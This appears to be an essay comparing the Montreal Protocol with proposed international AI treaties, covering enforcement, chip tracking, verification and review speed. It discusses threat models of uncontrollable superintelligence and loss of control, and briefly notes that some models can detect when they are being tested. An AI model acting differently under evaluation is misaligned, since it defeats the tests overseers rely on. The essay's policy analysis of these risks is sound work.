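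Supporters of an AI treaty do not expect trade measures to be enough. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues describes enforcement that begins with sanctions and restrictions on assets. If these fail, it recognises a right to make narrow cyber and military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. The Montreal Protocol's harshest measure against a non-member was to stop trading with it in CFCs and some related goods. The difference reflects the danger MIRI sees. One country that kept using CFCs would have slowed the ozone layer's recovery, whereas MIRI believes a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

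### A small number of producers

The strongest similarity between the two cases is the small number of companies involved. In AI, chip supply is even more concentrated than model development. Scher estimates that about three factories make nearly all advanced processors and argues that inspectors could track everything that leaves them.

Large data centres would also be hard to hide. One widely used AI chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a building with 50,000 of them uses as much electricity as a fair-sized town. But the treaty Scher describes would cover any group of more than about eight chips, which cost $200,000 to $300,000, and he is unsure whether inspectors could find all the small ones.

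With so few companies, governments know whom to invite and inspect. But concentration alone did not produce agreement on CFCs, since the same few firms dominated production throughout the deadlock of 1983–85. Chesterman also points out that a few AI companies now decide what to build, how fast and with which safeguards, and that governments depend on them for technical knowledge. The French and Italian governments relied on CFC producers in much the same way, and both resisted stricter controls.

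### No substitute and a much larger loss

Grundmann thinks governments could agree on CFCs largely because there were cheap substitutes. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* rejects the claim that alternatives were ready in advance and describes targets that were "initially beyond reach", with temporary exemptions for essential uses. Both accounts are partly right, since substitutes for CFCs in sprays existed long before the Protocol, while those for refrigeration reached the market after it.

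Pielke quotes Karen Litfin, who described a chicken-and-egg problem in which "without regulation there could be no substitutes" but few people would regulate without the promise of substitutes. In 1980 DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, but it did not begin commercial production until regulation had created a market.

A substitute for advanced AI is much harder to identify than one for CFCs. A refrigerator needs a fluid with certain properties, and several chemicals have them. Customers want general ability from an advanced model, and that ability is also the source of the danger. Scher says that more powerful AI is directly more dangerous. Specialised systems could do some of the work, and Barnett would still allow training in narrow, safe fields. Finke discusses AI with mathematically provable safety, which is the nearest thing to a true substitute, but notes that many developers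 treat it as unachievable. Regulation might encourage research on it, as it did for CFC substitutes, but chemists already had promising candidates in 1987.

Governments would also give up far more. Scher puts the CFC market at around $10 billion and Nvidia's stock market value at $4 trillion. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first appears to measure sales and the second reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Scher allows for this and suggests that the AI industry is very roughly 30 times larger. The Los Angeles Times' figure of $2.7 billion for the CFC market in 1988 would widen the gap.

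Expected benefits matter as much as present sales. Nobody thought that CFCs would transform the economy, whereas Finke assumes that governments negotiating over AI would expect it to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. The Toronto Group could argue that unnecessary controls on sprays would do little harm, but no one can say that of a halt to advanced AI. A limit that delays new medicines or cheaper services also harms people, and its supporters have to show that the danger outweighs that harm.

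### Military value and rivals who do not trust each other

The United States and the Community competed in trade but were allies in defence, and neither feared that the other would use CFCs to threaten it. If a government cheated on the Protocol, its companies might make some money and the ozone layer would recover a little more slowly.

AI can help armed forces choose targets, find weaknesses in enemy computers and make decisions faster. A government that slows down therefore risks its security as well as its income. Barnett concludes that lasting restraint would require each state to verify that its rivals were complying. But states may have chips in secret military sites and refuse to let foreign inspectors in. Even an honest government might not be able to prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, because a model is only a set of computer files.

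This is why arms control is in some ways a better guide than Montreal. Finke points out that governments accepted foreign inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. He expects a stronger belief in the dangers of AI would make governments less protective of their sovereignty. Scher argues that a superintelligence nobody could control would destroy the country that built it, so it would give no military advantage.

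If both governments accepted Scher's argument, most of their conflict over superintelligence would disappear, because each would have its own reason to stop. They would still compete over less capable systems, which are useful to armies and remain under human control. The argument also depends on the claim that experts dispute most. For now, Bessent defends the American lead as protection against China, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a camp that thinks treaties will be infeasible for years and would rather coordinate through existing institutions.

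Predictions about a rival can be wrong. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay comparing the climate and AI movements, recalls that many climate campaigners saw China as an obstacle after it refused binding targets. China now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels. The Community likewise went from an opponent of CFC controls to a partial leader on ozone within about five years. Both changes became much easier once there was a profitable alternative to sell.

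### Many harms and no common unit

Ozone-depleting potentials allowed the Protocol to treat several gases as one group. These values were approximate, but they reduced a scientific question to a calculation that officials could check.

No comparable measure expresses a cyberattack as an equivalent number of lost jobs or chance of losing control of AI. Finke expects governments to weigh these dangers differently, so even an expert council that measured each one perfectly could not tell governments what total was acceptable. A country worried about unemployment and one worried about biological weapons might need quite different rules.

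Schwab suggests testing what models can do and barring the release of any model that exceeds set levels of ability. She argues that Montreal worked because scientists gave policymakers specific indicators to act on. Scientists did supply the weights for each gas, but governments reached the 50 percent cut by bargaining. Tests measure ability more directly than a count of operations does. But some models can detect when they are being tested, and Finke adds that nobody has yet defined levels of ability that a determined developer could not get round.

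Grundmann's advice on climate may be more useful for AI than his warning about ozone. He suggests breaking a wicked problem into smaller ones, each with its own measures of success. A ban on AI control of nuclear launches, a duty to report certain incidents and a system for tracking chips would each be narrow enough to check. None would deal with AI risk as a whole, and governments could carry out all three while the most capable models became more dangerous.

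### The speed of change

The negotiators had time because CFCs took years to reach the stratosphere, and the thirty months of talks between Vienna and Montreal added only modestly to the eventual damage. The parties could then spread the Protocol's cuts over about a decade and review them every four years.

Four years is a long time in AI. At the lower of Barnett's rates, better methods would reduce the computing needed for a given ability 81-fold (3⁴) between two such reviews. At the higher rate, they would reduce it almost 13 million-fold, which is hard to believe over so long a period but shows how unreliable a fixed limit would be. An AI treaty would need reviews every few months. Governments would find that difficult, given that they took eight months to agree on a date for CFC reductions.

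Some mistakes with AI would also be harder to reverse. CFCs stayed in the air for decades, but governments could stop emissions and let the stock decline. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. He also thinks governments may not recognise their last chance to impose limits, and he recommends preparing early by tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated. These steps would cost relatively little and would not commit anyone to a halt, so they are the part of his proposal closest to the Toronto Group's case for starting with sprays.

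Finke instead borrows the Vienna Convention's two stages, in which governments first agreed to cooperate on research and only later accepted limits, but reverses their order because AI moves so much faster. Governments would accept a limit on computing at once, then spend up to five years deciding what evidence would allow them to relax it. This avoids the Convention's main weakness, which was that CFC production kept growing while governments talked. But governments would have to make their largest sacrifice at the beginning, when they know least about the danger, and in 1985 the Community would not accept even a 20 percent cut on those terms.
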